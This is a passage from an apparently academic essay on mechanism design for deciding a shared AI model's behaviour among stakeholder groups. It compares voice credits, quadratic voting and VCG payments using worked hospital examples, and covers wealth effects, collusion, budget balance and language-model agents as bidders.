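Credits become useful when there is more than one issue. Suppose the three groups must also choose between two ways of writing referral letters, X and Y. Group 1 has 120 units of well-being at stake and wants X. Groups 2 and 3 want Y, with 30 and 10 units at stake. Each group has 100 credits and expects one more vote to matter equally on either issue. It gets the most from its budget by dividing its votes in proportion to its stakes. With stakes of $u_1$ and $u_2$, its votes on issue $k$ are

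$$v_k = \frac{10\,u_k}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}},$$

where the 10 is the square root of the budget. Group 1's stakes are 50 and 120, so the denominator is 130.

| Group | Stake in the model's caution | Votes | Stake in the letters | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 for cautious | 3.85 | 120 for X | 9.23 |
| 2 | 72 for permissive | 9.23 | 30 for Y | 3.85 |
| 3 | 24 for permissive | 9.23 | 10 for Y | 3.85 |

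The permissive model wins by 18.46 to 3.85, and X wins by 9.23 to 7.69. Both results are better for total well-being, by 96 to 50 for the permissive model and 120 to 40 for X. Simple majorities would choose the permissive model and Y, so group 1 would get neither outcome it wants. Under VCG payments, group 1 would get both the cautious model and X.

This outcome depends on how the groups expect each other to vote. Groups 2 and 3 could each spend 50 credits on each issue. They would then have a combined 14.14 votes on each, and group 1 can't cast more than 10 on either, so they would win both. With four issues, an even split gives them 10 votes on each, which group 1 can match on one of them. With five, it gives them only 8.94, so group 1 can win any one issue by spending its whole budget there. Credits therefore protect a minority much better when there are many decisions.

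The example also shows that voice credits are not a strictly truthful mechanism, because a group's best vote depends on what the others do. If group 1 is sure that the permissive model will win, it should ignore that issue and spend all its credits on X. A provider looking at the votes would then wrongly conclude that group 1 doesn't care about caution. Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit on truthful methods without payments is the reason to accept this weakness, since a scheme without money can do better in the worst case only if it gives up strict truthfulness.

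A provider could try to restore the guarantee by charging groups the VCG payment in credits. Lalley and Weyl explain that VCG requires large and very uncertain payments, which makes it hard to run on anything but real money. A group might use up a year's credits on one decision without knowing the charge beforehand. Under quadratic voting, the group chooses how many credits to spend on each vote.

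### Strong feelings and equal budgets

Voice credits measure how much a group cares about one issue compared with its other issues, not compared with other groups. Group 3's stakes are a third of group 2's on both issues, yet the two groups cast identical votes.

In the example, this does no harm until a fourth group joins. Suppose group 4 has 2.4 units at stake in the permissive model and 1 in Y. Its stakes are in the same ratio as group 2's, so it also casts 9.23 votes for the permissive model and 3.85 for Y. Y now beats X by 11.54 votes to 9.23, although Y is worth 41 units of well-being and X is worth 120. Group 1 loses 120 units because a group with little at stake voted with a full budget.

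This happens because each group divides its credits so that one more would be worth the same to it on any issue, but that worth differs between groups. An extra credit would add 50 times as much expected well-being for group 1 as for group 4. In the money version, someone with little at stake buys few votes because they could spend the money on other things. Group 4 can use its credits only for votes, so it spends them even though it has little at stake.

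Supporters can defend equal budgets as the fairness that people expect from elections. One person, one vote also ignores differences in how much people care, and credits at least let each person decide where to use their influence. Nobody can easily prove that one group's feelings are 50 times stronger than another's, and a provider that gave out credits according to claimed stakes would again encourage groups to exaggerate. This defence is good when the participants are citizens who will all use a public assistant for years, but less convincing if group 4 is a hospital that uses the model twice a month.

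Giving more credits to groups with more at stake would require someone to judge the stakes, and equal budgets mainly appeal to people who don't trust anyone to do that.

### Splitting accounts and trading votes

The squared price makes one large account weaker than several small ones. A group that spends 100 credits from one account on a single issue gets 10 votes. If it splits the credits evenly among four accounts, each gets 5 votes, for a total of 20. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over $m$ accounts multiplies the group's votes by $\sqrt{m}$. If the provider gives every new account its own 100 credits, four accounts get 40 votes.

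In the example with three groups, group 2 could double its votes on both issues by splitting its budget among four accounts. Y would then get 11.54 votes and win instead of X. Sun and colleagues found that groups in fine-tuning can gain by overstating their size, and a group can do much the same here by registering each department separately. A provider that uses voice credits has to verify who is behind each account and decide whether credits belong to organisations or to individuals. Sixteen people with 100 credits each can cast 160 votes on an issue, while one hospital with the same total of 1,600 credits can cast only 40.

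Separate groups can gain a similar advantage by cooperating. Suppose one group cares only about the model's caution and another only about the letters. On their own, each gets 10 votes on the issue it cares about. If each agrees to spend 50 credits on each issue, together they get 14.14 votes on each. The trade works because the first votes on any issue take fewer credits than later ones, so a group gets more votes in total by splitting its credits between the two issues.

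Georgescu and colleagues show how widely this applies. In one example, two voters rearrange their votes on three options without changing any of the totals, and one spends 74 credits instead of 77 while the other spends 89 instead of 102. Two voters on opposite sides of an issue can also save credits by agreeing to cancel some of their votes. Some of these deals are good, since credits are meant to encourage groups to give way on minor issues to get what they need on major ones. But two groups that raise their totals from 10 to 14.14 votes through a deal can also defeat a third group that has 12 votes and more at stake.

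Selling influence for money is harder to defend, because it brings back the inequality that equal budgets remove. A ban on transferring credits wouldn't prevent it, because a buyer would get more votes by paying other groups to vote its way. If a rich group bought 300 credits and added them to its own 100, it could cast 20 votes on one issue. If it instead paid three other groups to spend their 100 credits each on its side, that side would have 40 votes.

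The usual protection is a secret ballot, since a buyer won't pay for a vote that nobody can prove. Georgescu and colleagues recommend complete secrecy, and Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, propose systems for the money version that combine anonymous payments with voting methods whose results people can check. Georgescu and colleagues also report Weyl's result that a coalition must be large relative to the electorate to do serious damage. They consider such a coalition unlikely in a place the size of California, but if only three hospitals vote, any two that collude are most of the electorate. Each hospital can also subtract its own votes from the published totals to see what the other two cast combined.

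### Who writes the questions

Equal budgets don't give equal influence to people who can't put questions on the ballot. Suppose the provider combines the two issues in the three-group example into one choice between "permissive and Y" and "cautious and X". Every group then spends all its credits on that single question. "Permissive and Y" wins by 20 votes to 10, although it is worth 136 units of well-being and the alternative is worth 170. With the same preferences and credits, all three groups would vote for "permissive and X" if the provider offered it against "cautious and Y".

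A group can also drain an opponent's budget by adding a harmful proposal to the ballot. Suppose group 2 proposes to stop the assistant from answering group 1's staff at night. If this passed, group 1 would lose 120 units and nobody would benefit. If group 1 takes the threat as seriously as the other issues, it casts 6.78 votes against the proposal and only 6.78 for X. Nobody votes for the proposal, but Y beats X by 7.69 to 6.78. Group 1 would have done better to ignore the proposal, but it can't be sure of that beforehand and could lose a lot if it guesses wrong.

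Groups can also exploit repeated votes when the provider retrains the model every month. Groups 2 and 3 could save the credits they had planned to spend on Y and let group 1 spend 85 credits to get X. If they raise the issue again before anyone receives new credits, group 1 has only 15 left, enough for 3.85 votes. Groups 2 and 3 together cast 7.69 and get Y.

The provider could publish the full list of questions before it hands out credits and refuse to reopen any of them until the next budget. It could also require credits to add a question, which would discourage decoys but also honest proposals. None of these rules would stop the provider from writing the ballot to suit itself.

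Real training also offers more than two possible models. Georgescu and colleagues let voters vote for or against any number of options, with a single budget for all of them. Four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third cost $16 + 9 + 1 = 26$ credits. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of an option doesn't divide its supporters. The proof assumes that voters rate each option separately and don't change their votes on the others when the copy appears. But a voter can sometimes do better by giving another option more votes than their true favourite. A group that thinks its favourite model has no chance may spend its credits on a tolerable one, and if enough groups think the same about a model that many of them like best, that model gets almost no votes.

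### Saved votes and equal budgets for AI agents

Other artificial currencies price votes more simply. In the storable votes system that the economist Alessandra Casella described in 2005, committee members can save votes from one decision for a later one. Two votes on the same issue cost twice as much as one. Lalley and Weyl object that a linear price gives control to the voters who care most.

The objection is easiest to see if every vote has the same chance of mattering, because a voter then puts every vote on the issue where they have the most at stake. Suppose five groups each have 10 units at stake on one issue and 9 on another. They all put their votes on the first, so a single opposing group with 10 units at stake on the second can win it, even though the five groups have 45 units at stake there between them. With quadratic prices, the five groups would divide their votes almost evenly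 and win both.

But storable votes sometimes do better. With a flat price, group 4 would spend all its credits on the permissive model and none on Y, so X would win. The quadratic price is best when a credit is worth the same to everyone, and equal budgets don't guarantee that. Storable votes are also easier to explain, which matters if patients will be using them.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes that every user's AI agent start with the same amount of a virtual currency and use it to bid for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction. Everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of goods.

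That test is useful for computing time or delivery slots, because each user gets a separate share. A shared model gives everyone the same behaviours, so users have no separate shares to envy. The agents could still use equal budgets to vote on those behaviours, and could follow hundreds of small questions that their users would never have time to read. This would provide the long series of decisions that the theory of voice credits requires.

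Tomašev and colleagues propose equal endowments to address the problem that some users will have more capable agents than others. Equal endowments give the agents equal purchasing power, but not equal skill in using it. A capable agent would recognise a decoy, find partners for a vote trade and notice when the other side had run out of credits. A less capable agent might lose by dividing the same 100 credits honestly between the issues.

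## Whether willingness to pay measures what matters

Voice credits keep wealth out of a vote by giving everyone the same budget. A provider that charges money needs some other reason to think that the dollars a group offers reflect how much the outcome matters to it. In the three-group example, the dollars are misleading because money is worth 2.4 times as much to groups 2 and 3 as to group 1. The cautious model wins in dollars (50 to 40), even though the permissive one produces more well-being (96 to 50). The theory of charges excludes such cases by assuming quasi-linear utility, so the case for payment depends on how often that assumption is roughly true.

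### What quasi-linear utility assumes

Quasi-linear utility implies no wealth effects, so a group would pay the same for the cautious model after gaining a million dollars as after losing one. It also implies that budgets never bind, so a group that values a model at $50,000 can always pay that much. When a designer adds up different groups' bids to measure well-being, quasi-linearity further implies that losing a dollar hurts every group equally.

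Willingness to pay is close to an accurate measure of what an outcome is worth to a large organisation when the sums at stake are small. A charge of $40,000 is 0.02% of the budget of a hospital that spends $200 million a year, and the hospital's next dollar is worth practically the same before and after it pays. A company that can borrow on ordinary terms can spend more than it has in its account. If two companies both want profit and pay similar interest, a dollar is worth about the same to each. The case is less clear for departments inside a hospital, many of which have a fixed annual allowance and can't borrow. A department that would lose its unspent money at the end of the year may bid far more than the outcome is worth to it.

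When stakes are small, a payment hardly changes what money is worth to the group that makes it. But money can still be worth more to one group than to another, so the problem of the exchange rate remains. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) uses surveys of happiness and life satisfaction to estimate that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.26. By that estimate, an extra dollar is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income, which is the ratio in the example, even if only one dollar is at stake. The estimate assumes that people use happiness scales in comparable ways, which some economists doubt.

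*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) lists other reasons the assumption fails, including a dislike of risk, a delay between payment and benefit, and currencies that people can't freely exchange, such as points. Voice credits are such a currency, so the assumption still fails when they replace money.

### How wealth enters the fine-tuning charge

The charge that Sun and colleagues designed for fine-tuning gives each group a reason to report its size honestly, if utility is quasi-linear. Now suppose that money matters more to some groups than to others. Let $w$ be a group's true size, $v(\theta)$ its average score for the model, $p$ its charge and $m$ its marginal value of money. Its well-being is

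$$w\,v(\theta) - m\,p \;=\; m\left(\frac{w}{m}\,v(\theta) - p\right).$$

Multiplying by a fixed positive number doesn't change which report is best, so the group's best report is the one that maximizes the expression in brackets. That expression is the utility of a group with $w/m$ members and a marginal value of money of 1. Such a group does best by reporting its size honestly, so the real group does best by reporting $w/m$. A group of 3 reports 6 if money matters half as much to it ($m = 0.5$), and 1 if money matters three times as much ($m = 3$).

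Suppose the emergency ward and the psychiatric clinic now have three members each, and the scores, drift constant and starting model are unchanged. The clinic reports honestly. The last two columns show, in units of well-being, the ward's value minus what it loses by paying the charge.

| Size the ward reports | Chance of a blunt answer | Value to the ward | Charge | Net if $m = 1$ | Net if $m = 0.5$ |
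|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2.25 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 82% | 2.73 | 0.95 | 1.77 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 95% | 2.93 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 2.21 |

The ward should report 3 if money counts fully for it, and 6 if money counts half as much. In the second case, the clinic's average score falls from 0.75 to 0.59.

Sun and colleagues' published figures fit the same pattern. In their test with three groups, the group that claimed twice its true size got a value of 3.54 and paid 5.37, so lying left it worse off. If money mattered half as much to that group, the payment would reduce its well-being by only about 2.69, leaving it 0.86 ahead, compared with 0.74 for an honest report. Claiming three times its size would do no better than honesty, to within rounding, so the best claim is twice the true size, as the formula predicts.

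Normalising reward models does not prevent this. It stops a rich group from multiplying all its scores by ten, but the group's wealth then affects the size it reports. Sun and colleagues set a public upper limit on reported sizes, which restrains a rich group only if the size it wants to report is above the limit. Checking every group's headcount would help more, but groups could still exaggerate the difference between their scores. If the ward has to report 3, it can score guarded answers at 0 instead of 0.5. This doubles the difference between its two scores, so the provider trains the same model as if the ward had reported 6, and charges it the same 0.95.

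The VCG payment still gives the groups no reason to misstate their willingness to pay. Ma and colleagues show this in general for parties whose well-being falls linearly with what they pay, each at its own rate. The provider then picks the option with the largest total willingness to pay in dollars. To pick the option with the largest total well-being, it would also need to know $m$, which the bids don't reveal.

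Quadratic voting has the same weakness when people pay for votes with money. A voter with $u$ units of well-being at stake, and a chance $p$ that one more vote changes the result, picks the number of votes $v$ that maximises $p\,u\,v - m\,v^2$. The answer is

$$v = \frac{p\,u}{2m}.$$

Halving the marginal value of money, $m$, doubles the number of votes and quadruples the amount spent, so the three groups' votes follow what they would pay and not their stakes in well-being. A steeper price would weaken the effect of wealth, but it would weaken the effect of strong feelings to the same extent. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$, either halving $m$ or doubling the stake would bring only 1.4 times as many votes.

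### When a group can't pay its charge

Suppose group 1 values the cautious model at $50,000 but has only $25,000. If it reports $50,000, the provider trains the cautious model and bills the group $40,000, which it can't pay. The group has to either default or report less than the model is worth to it, so the ordinary VCG charge no longer makes honesty its best strategy.

With only two models, the provider can solve this by asking each group for the most it could and would pay. Group 1 reports 25, the permissive model wins by 40 to 25, and nobody can gain by lying. Ma and colleagues prove that, when there are two options, payments can be set so that groups report truthfully under almost any wealth effect. But group 1's report now depends on how much money it has, even though its stake in the outcome hasn't changed.

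With three models, even this solution fails. Suppose the provider can train a strict, a mixed or a loose model. Group 1 values them at 50, 30 and 0, and still has 25 to spend. Groups 2 and 3 together would pay nothing for the strict model, 10 for the mixed one and 20 for the loose one.

| | Strict | Mixed | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most group 1 could and would pay | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total with that report | 25 | 35 | 20 |
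| Total if group 1 claims only 5 for the mixed model | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| VCG charge to group 1 if this model wins | 20 | 10 | 0 |

If group 1 is honest about what it can pay, it gets the mixed model for 10 and gains 20. If it pretends to dislike the mixed model, it gets the strict one for 20 and gains 30. The group does prefer strict to mixed, but its honest report can't show this because its budget is limited, and the false report can.

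Ma and colleagues explain why no better payment rule can fix this in general. A truthful mechanism must set each group's price for each model using only the other groups' reports, and must give the group the model it likes best at those prices. When the groups share one model, that model has to be every group's favourite at that group's own prices. VCG prices achieve this if the extra amount a group will pay for one model over another stays the same however much it has already been charged. A tight budget breaks that condition, and so does any ordinary wealth effect that makes a group less willing to spend each further dollar.

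Their main theorem covers choices among three or more options. It applies to mechanisms that don't use chance, never pay the groups, allow every option to win, and never leave an honest group worse off than if it got its worst option for free. If all but one of the groups might have preferences that break the condition, the only truthful mechanism of this kind lets one fixed group choose an option from a fixed price list. A second theorem drops the requirements about payments to groups and honest groups' losses. It covers groups for which money may be worth slightly more under one option than under another, as it might be if a cautious model saved a hospital some legal costs. The result is still a dictatorship, however small that difference is.

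These theorems rule out exact truthfulness across a wide range of possible preferences. Ma and colleagues don't estimate how much a group could gain by lying, and when the charge is a tiny fraction of a hospital's budget, the gain is probably tiny too. They also assume that well-being falls continuously as payment rises, so their model fits a group that can borrow at a high interest rate better than one with a fixed limit on what it can pay.

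Economists have studied absolute budget limits mainly in auctions of separate items. *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) looks for auctions with Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning that no later trade could help somebody without hurting anyone else. It proves that when budgets are private, no auction without randomness can always produce such an outcome while also being truthful, never paying bidders and never leaving an honest bidder with a loss. *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, by Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, finds that under standard assumptions no nontrivial truthful auction sells every item.

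The problem is easier when budgets are publicly known. Dobzinski and colleagues show that a "clinching auction" then has all the properties they want. The price rises step by step, and a bidder secures an item once its rivals can no longer afford to take them all. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) restores truthfulness with private budgets by adding randomness. It also shows that when the goods are divisible, bidders in the clinching auction can't gain by understating their budgets, so the remaining problem is overstatement. Hospitals with published accounts would find it hard to overstate their budgets. But these auctions divide up goods, and *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) shows that the positive result disappears, even with public budgets, if bidders may value combinations of items in arbitrary ways.

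*Mechanism Design without Quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020) examines truthful charging more broadly. According to Ma and colleagues, who summarise an earlier version, it describes truthful mechanisms as price lists and finds that, if the range of preferences is rich enough, the decision rule determines what the mechanism collects. Its applications include the sale of a single item. Truthful auctions without quasi-linear utility exist when each bidder wants one object. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) singles out one that also treats equal bidders equally. Bidders for separate objects can each get their favourite at the going prices, but groups that share a model can't each get their favourite version of it.

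### What people would accept to give something up

Quasi-linear utility also implies that a group willing to pay at most $30,000 to get the permissive model would give it up for anything over $30,000. In experiments and surveys, however, people usually ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

Horowitz and McConnell (2002), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, compared what people would accept to give something up with what they would pay to get it, across 45 studies. On average, people asked for about seven times what they would pay. The ratio was about 3 for ordinary private goods and about 10 for public goods and other goods that people don't normally buy. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A New Meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity*, found a typical ratio of 3.3 across 76 studies, using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme answers.

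People can't pay more than they have but can ask for any amount, which explains part of the gap between what they would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. They also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they ask for more when nothing else could replace what they are giving up. Some of the gap may come from the experiments themselves. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, found no gap for coffee mugs once participants had practised and understood the procedure. The values of a public assistant are more like the public goods in these studies than like mugs, so the gap is likely to be large for citizens, though it should be smaller for a hospital's finance office.

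In the three-group example, a modest gap is enough to change the decision. If the permissive model is already in use, the provider asks groups 2 and 3 what they would accept to give it up. If they ask for more than 1.25 times the 40 they would pay to get it, the total exceeds group 1's 50 and the permissive model stays. If the cautious model is already in use, groups 2 and 3 offer 40, group 1 asks for at least 50, and the cautious model stays. The decision then depends on which model the provider trained first. Under VCG, every group reports what it would pay, so none is treated as having a prior claim. That is reasonable for three hospitals commissioning a new model, but much less so when a sale would take away answers that patients already rely on.

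### Weighting bids by income

A provider could multiply each group's bid by $k_i$, an estimate of what money is worth to that group. Ma and colleagues describe a weighted VCG payment that allows this without giving any group a reason to lie about its willingness to pay. The provider charges each group the weighted loss it causes the others, divided by its own $k_i$.

With weights of 1 for group 1 and 2.4 for groups 2 and 3, the permissive model wins by 96 to 50. Without group 2, the cautious model would have won by 50 to 24, so group 2's participation reduces the other groups' weighted value by 26. Dividing 26 by group 2's weight of 2.4 gives the amount it pays, about $10,800 for an outcome it values at $30,000. Groups 1 and 3 pay nothing. Any weight above 1.25 for groups 2 and 3 produces the same winner, so the estimate doesn't have to be precise here.

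The provider has to base the weights on something other than the groups' own claims. If group 1 could pass as poor and get a weight of 2.4, it would win 120 to 96, pay $40,000 and gain $10,000. A government could use tax records to set the weights for a citizens' assistant, but a rich group could still fund a poor one to bid on its behalf. Income is also only a rough guide to what money is worth to someone with debts or a disability.

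It isn't clear what the weight should measure for organisations. A well-funded hospital may serve poor patients, and a low weight for the hospital would reduce the patients' influence too. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, allows similar weights based on income, but it applies them to the households a policy affects, whereas the weighted charge applies them to bidders.

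### Leaving fairness to the tax system

Some economists would let the provider decide by total willingness to pay and leave inequality to the state. Their argument builds on a test Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Group 1 could pay $30,000 to group 2 and $10,000 to group 3 in exchange for the cautious model and keep a gain of $10,000. Nobody would then be worse off than with the permissive model, but the test doesn't require group 1 to actually make the payments.

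*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the best-known defence of this division of labour. A rule that favours the poor discourages people from earning more, just as a tax does, and it leads to worse outcomes in the area it governs. Society could therefore do better by choosing the efficient rule and redistributing through taxes. For a shared model, this means the provider should train the cautious model and the government should help groups 2 and 3 in some other way.

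The argument depends on a government actually redistributing money. It is strong where a government already redistributes as much as its citizens think right, because a pound to the poor is then worth no more to society than a pound to anybody else. A provider can't assume it operates in such a place, since a model may serve groups in several countries with no common tax system. General taxation also wouldn't single out the people who lost this decision.

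Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, believe that maximising total value is justified by the expectation that the gain will eventually reach everyone who contributed to it. They show that this expectation can fail even when the parties pay one another and no money leaves the group. In their example, with its free parameter set at 0.1, three students share a flat and value its rooms as follows, in hundreds of dollars.

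| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If they choose rooms in a random order, student 3 always takes room 3 and the other two each have an even chance of room 1. The expected values for students 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Giving student 1 room 1 for certain raises the total from 1.6 to 1.7. Under one set of payments, student 1 pays $47 and the others receive $23 each, and nobody prefers another student's room and payment to their own. Students 1 and 2 then get 0.43 each, less than under the random order, and student 3 gets 0.83. Student 3 is better off by 0.23, more than the whole 0.1 increase in the total, despite having done nothing to create that increase.

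Babaioff and Feige propose a different way of sharing the gain that guarantees each student at least what the random order would have given them. Their method requires everybody's true values, and they cite impossibility results showing that it can't work without them. A provider that knew the groups' true values wouldn't need charges to make them report truthfully.

### Inferring need from a low bid

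Inequality-aware market design tries to account for wealth that the designer can't observe. In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) model a market in which buyers and sellers differ in how much they value a good and how much they value money. Their behaviour reveals only the ratio of these two values. Someone who will sell for very little may not want the good, or may badly need cash. A designer who knows how often each is true can treat willingness to sell at a low price as evidence of need and choose the rules that produce the most well-being.

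If one side of the market is poorer on average, it can be best to charge buyers more than sellers receive and give the difference to the poorer side. If people on the same side differ enough in wealth, it can also be best to fix a price and ration trades by lottery. Poor sellers then get a higher price, but some people sell the good even though they value it more than the buyers do.

In the three-group example, suppose the provider knows from experience that groups bidding around 30 tend to have a marginal value of money of 2.4, and groups bidding around 50 a value of 1. It would like to count a bid of 30 as 72 and a bid of 50 as 50, but group 1 would then bid 30 to gain influence. Groups will bid honestly only if a higher bid never brings less influence, so the provider can do no better than count the two bids equally. In a market for separate goods, treating such bids equally leads to a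 lottery. For a shared model, it moves the rule towards one vote per group, and the permissive model wins by two to one.

A provider with millions of users might be able to learn how bids relate to income, but three hospitals are too few to show that relationship. The theory was also built for goods that each person uses separately.

### AI agents whose preferences change with the prompt

If AI agents do the bidding, they may also lack a stable willingness to pay for a charge to measure. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims to prove that VCG fails for agents built on language models. The same model can prefer option $a$ under one prompt and option $b$ under another. Guo's theorem states that for any payment scheme, there is some assignment of prompts under which honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

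The proof doesn't support this. In the proof, the agent has one actual prompt, and therefore one actual set of preferences, and the question is whether it would gain by bidding as if it had the other prompt. Such a bid is an ordinary lie, which the VCG payment already makes unprofitable. Let $D$ be how much more the agent values $a$ than $b$ under its actual prompt, and let $A$ be how much more the other agents value $a$ than $b$ in total. The provider picks $a$ on honest reports only if $D + A \ge 0$. If the agent lies and gets $b$, it loses $D$ and its charge rises by $A$, so its payoff changes by $-(D + A)$, which is never positive.

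Guo finds a profitable lie because the thesis reverses the sign of the VCG payment. Its formula is what the others get with the agent present minus what they would get without the agent, while VCG subtracts in the other order. Under the reversed formula, the lie changes the agent's payoff by $A - D$, which is positive whenever $A$ is larger than $D$. The formula also fails for bidders with completely fixed preferences. In the three-group example, it would pay group 1 $40,000 for the loss that group causes. Group 3 could claim 21, get the permissive model and collect $20,000, whereas the VCG rule would charge it $20,000.

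Guo also limits the claim in ways that would matter even if the proof were sound. A single bad assignment of prompts is enough to cause the failure, but such assignments may be rare in practice, and other kinds of mechanism may still work. Across 500 games in the thesis, four models from 2023 and 2024 departed from the best play 13% to 22% of the time. Changes of preference between prompts accounted for only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points of this, and mistakes in reasoning for the rest. These models are far behind current ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. But mistakes in reasoning are a good reason to follow Guo's practical suggestion of using mechanisms where the honest choice is obviously best at every step.

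Other work separates the effect of prompts on bidding from their effect on preferences. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) runs auctions among three language-model bidders and changes only the part of the prompt that explains the rules. Each bidder is told what the item is worth to it, so a change in its bid reflects a different understanding of the auction, not a different preference. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests a sealed-bid VCG auction and finds that whether agents bid truthfully depends on the model. In both cases the charge still rewards honesty, but an agent may not recognize this.

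A problem remains when the prompt changes what an agent asks for. VCG can only make the agent honest about the preferences it has at the time. If a hospital's agent bids 50 for the cautious model under one wording of its instructions and 20 under another, both bids may be honest, and the provider cannot tell from them which figure the hospital would endorse. The hospital could test several wordings before the auction and have a person approve the figure. It should also write the instructions itself, because a provider that supplied them could word them to raise the bids and its own revenue.

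## Where the money goes and who can game the charges

Even if a dollar were worth the same to every group and every bid were accurate, VCG payments could leave the groups worse off than a majority vote. In the three-group example, group 1 pays 40 (in thousands of dollars) for the cautious model, and somebody outside the three groups has to take the money. The cautious model is worth 50 to the groups in total, so they have 10 left after the charge. A majority vote would have given them the permissive model, which is worth 40, and charged nobody. The payments get the groups a model worth 10 more but cost them 40, so they gain only if more than 30 of the 40 comes back to them.

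### Sharing the money equally

Giving each group a third of the money collected would give groups 2 and 3 a reason to exaggerate. With honest reports, each group would get 13.33. If group 2 claims 39 instead of 30, the cautious model still wins, by 50 to 49, but group 1's charge rises to 49 and each rebate to 16.33. Group 3 can do the same, and if both do, the provider trains the wrong model.

| Claims of groups 2 and 3 | Model | Total charges | Rebate to each | Group 1 ends with | Group 2 | Group 3 |
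|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 (honest) | cautious | 40 | 13.33 | 23.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| 39 and 10 | cautious | 49 | 16.33 | 17.33 | 16.33 | 16.33 |
| 39 and 19 | permissive | 42 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

Compensating the losers is even worse, because if group 2 received whatever it claimed to have lost, it would have an incentive to claim more. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) states that a party's rebate is safe only if it depends solely on what the other parties report. The paper uses "burned" for a payment that no party can receive.

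### Why the payments can't always sum to zero

Budget balance means that payments among the groups sum to zero, so no money goes to or comes from outsiders. The basic impossibility result is that no mechanism can always pick the option with the largest total value, make honesty every party's best strategy and balance its budget. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) attributes this result to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who published it in 1979.

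Two parties are enough to see why. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be how much more each party values the cautious model than the permissive one, with each stake anywhere between −1 and 1. If we count the permissive model as worth zero, the largest total value is

$$V(t_1,t_2) = \max(t_1+t_2,\;0).$$

Bengt Holmström proved that when stakes can vary smoothly like this, every truthful charge for the best decision is the VCG payment plus or minus an amount that the party's own report can't affect. Party 1 therefore ends up with $V - h_1(t_2)$ and party 2 with $V - h_2(t_1)$, where the designer may choose the functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ freely. If no money enters or leaves, the two parties together must end up with exactly $V$. Adding their shares and rearranging gives

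$$V(t_1,t_2) = h_1(t_2) + h_2(t_1).$$

So the largest total value, $V$, must be the sum of one term that depends only on party 1's stake and another that depends only on party 2's. For any such function, $V(1,1) + V(-1,-1)$ equals $V(1,-1) + V(-1,1)$, because both sides contain the same four terms. But $V$ is 2 when both parties want the cautious model and 0 in the other three cases, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. Therefore no choice of $h_1$ and $h_2$ works.

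The proof depends on stakes between 1 and −1 being possible, though it never mentions them. *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, shows that a balanced, truthful and efficient mechanism exists if each party can have only two possible preferences. For example, if the stakes are always exactly 1 or −1, the provider could train the cautious model only when both parties ask for it, and charge nobody. When the parties disagree, the two models are worth the same in total, so either choice is efficient. This no longer holds if one party may care more than the other.

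### Charging for the expected effect

A designer can balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee that parties will report honestly. In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, proposed basing each party's payment on what everyone believes about the others' preferences rather than on what the others report. Under this expected-externality mechanism, each party receives the value that its report is expected to bring to the others. The others fund that payment, so all payments sum to zero.

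In the two-party case, suppose everyone believes that each stake is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If party 1 reports $t_1$, the provider trains the cautious model whenever $t_2$ is above $-t_1$, and the expected value of that to party 2 is

$$\int_{-t_1}^{1} \frac{t_2}{2}\,dt_2 = \frac{1-t_1^2}{4}.$$

Party 1 receives this amount and pays party 2 the corresponding amount, so party 1's net payment is $(t_1^2 - t_2^2)/4$. The price of a claim rises with the square of its strength, as in quadratic voting. If party 1's stake is 0.8 and party 2's is −0.4, the cautious model wins and party 1 pays 0.12 to party 2.

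Honesty is now the best strategy only on average, and only for a party that shares the common belief and expects the others to be honest. If party 1 knows that party 2 will report −0.4, it should report 0.41, which still wins and costs about 0.002. Three hospitals in the same city probably know this much about each other. D'Aspremont and colleagues also found that, with only two parties, no balanced and efficient scheme of this kind exists for some sets of beliefs.

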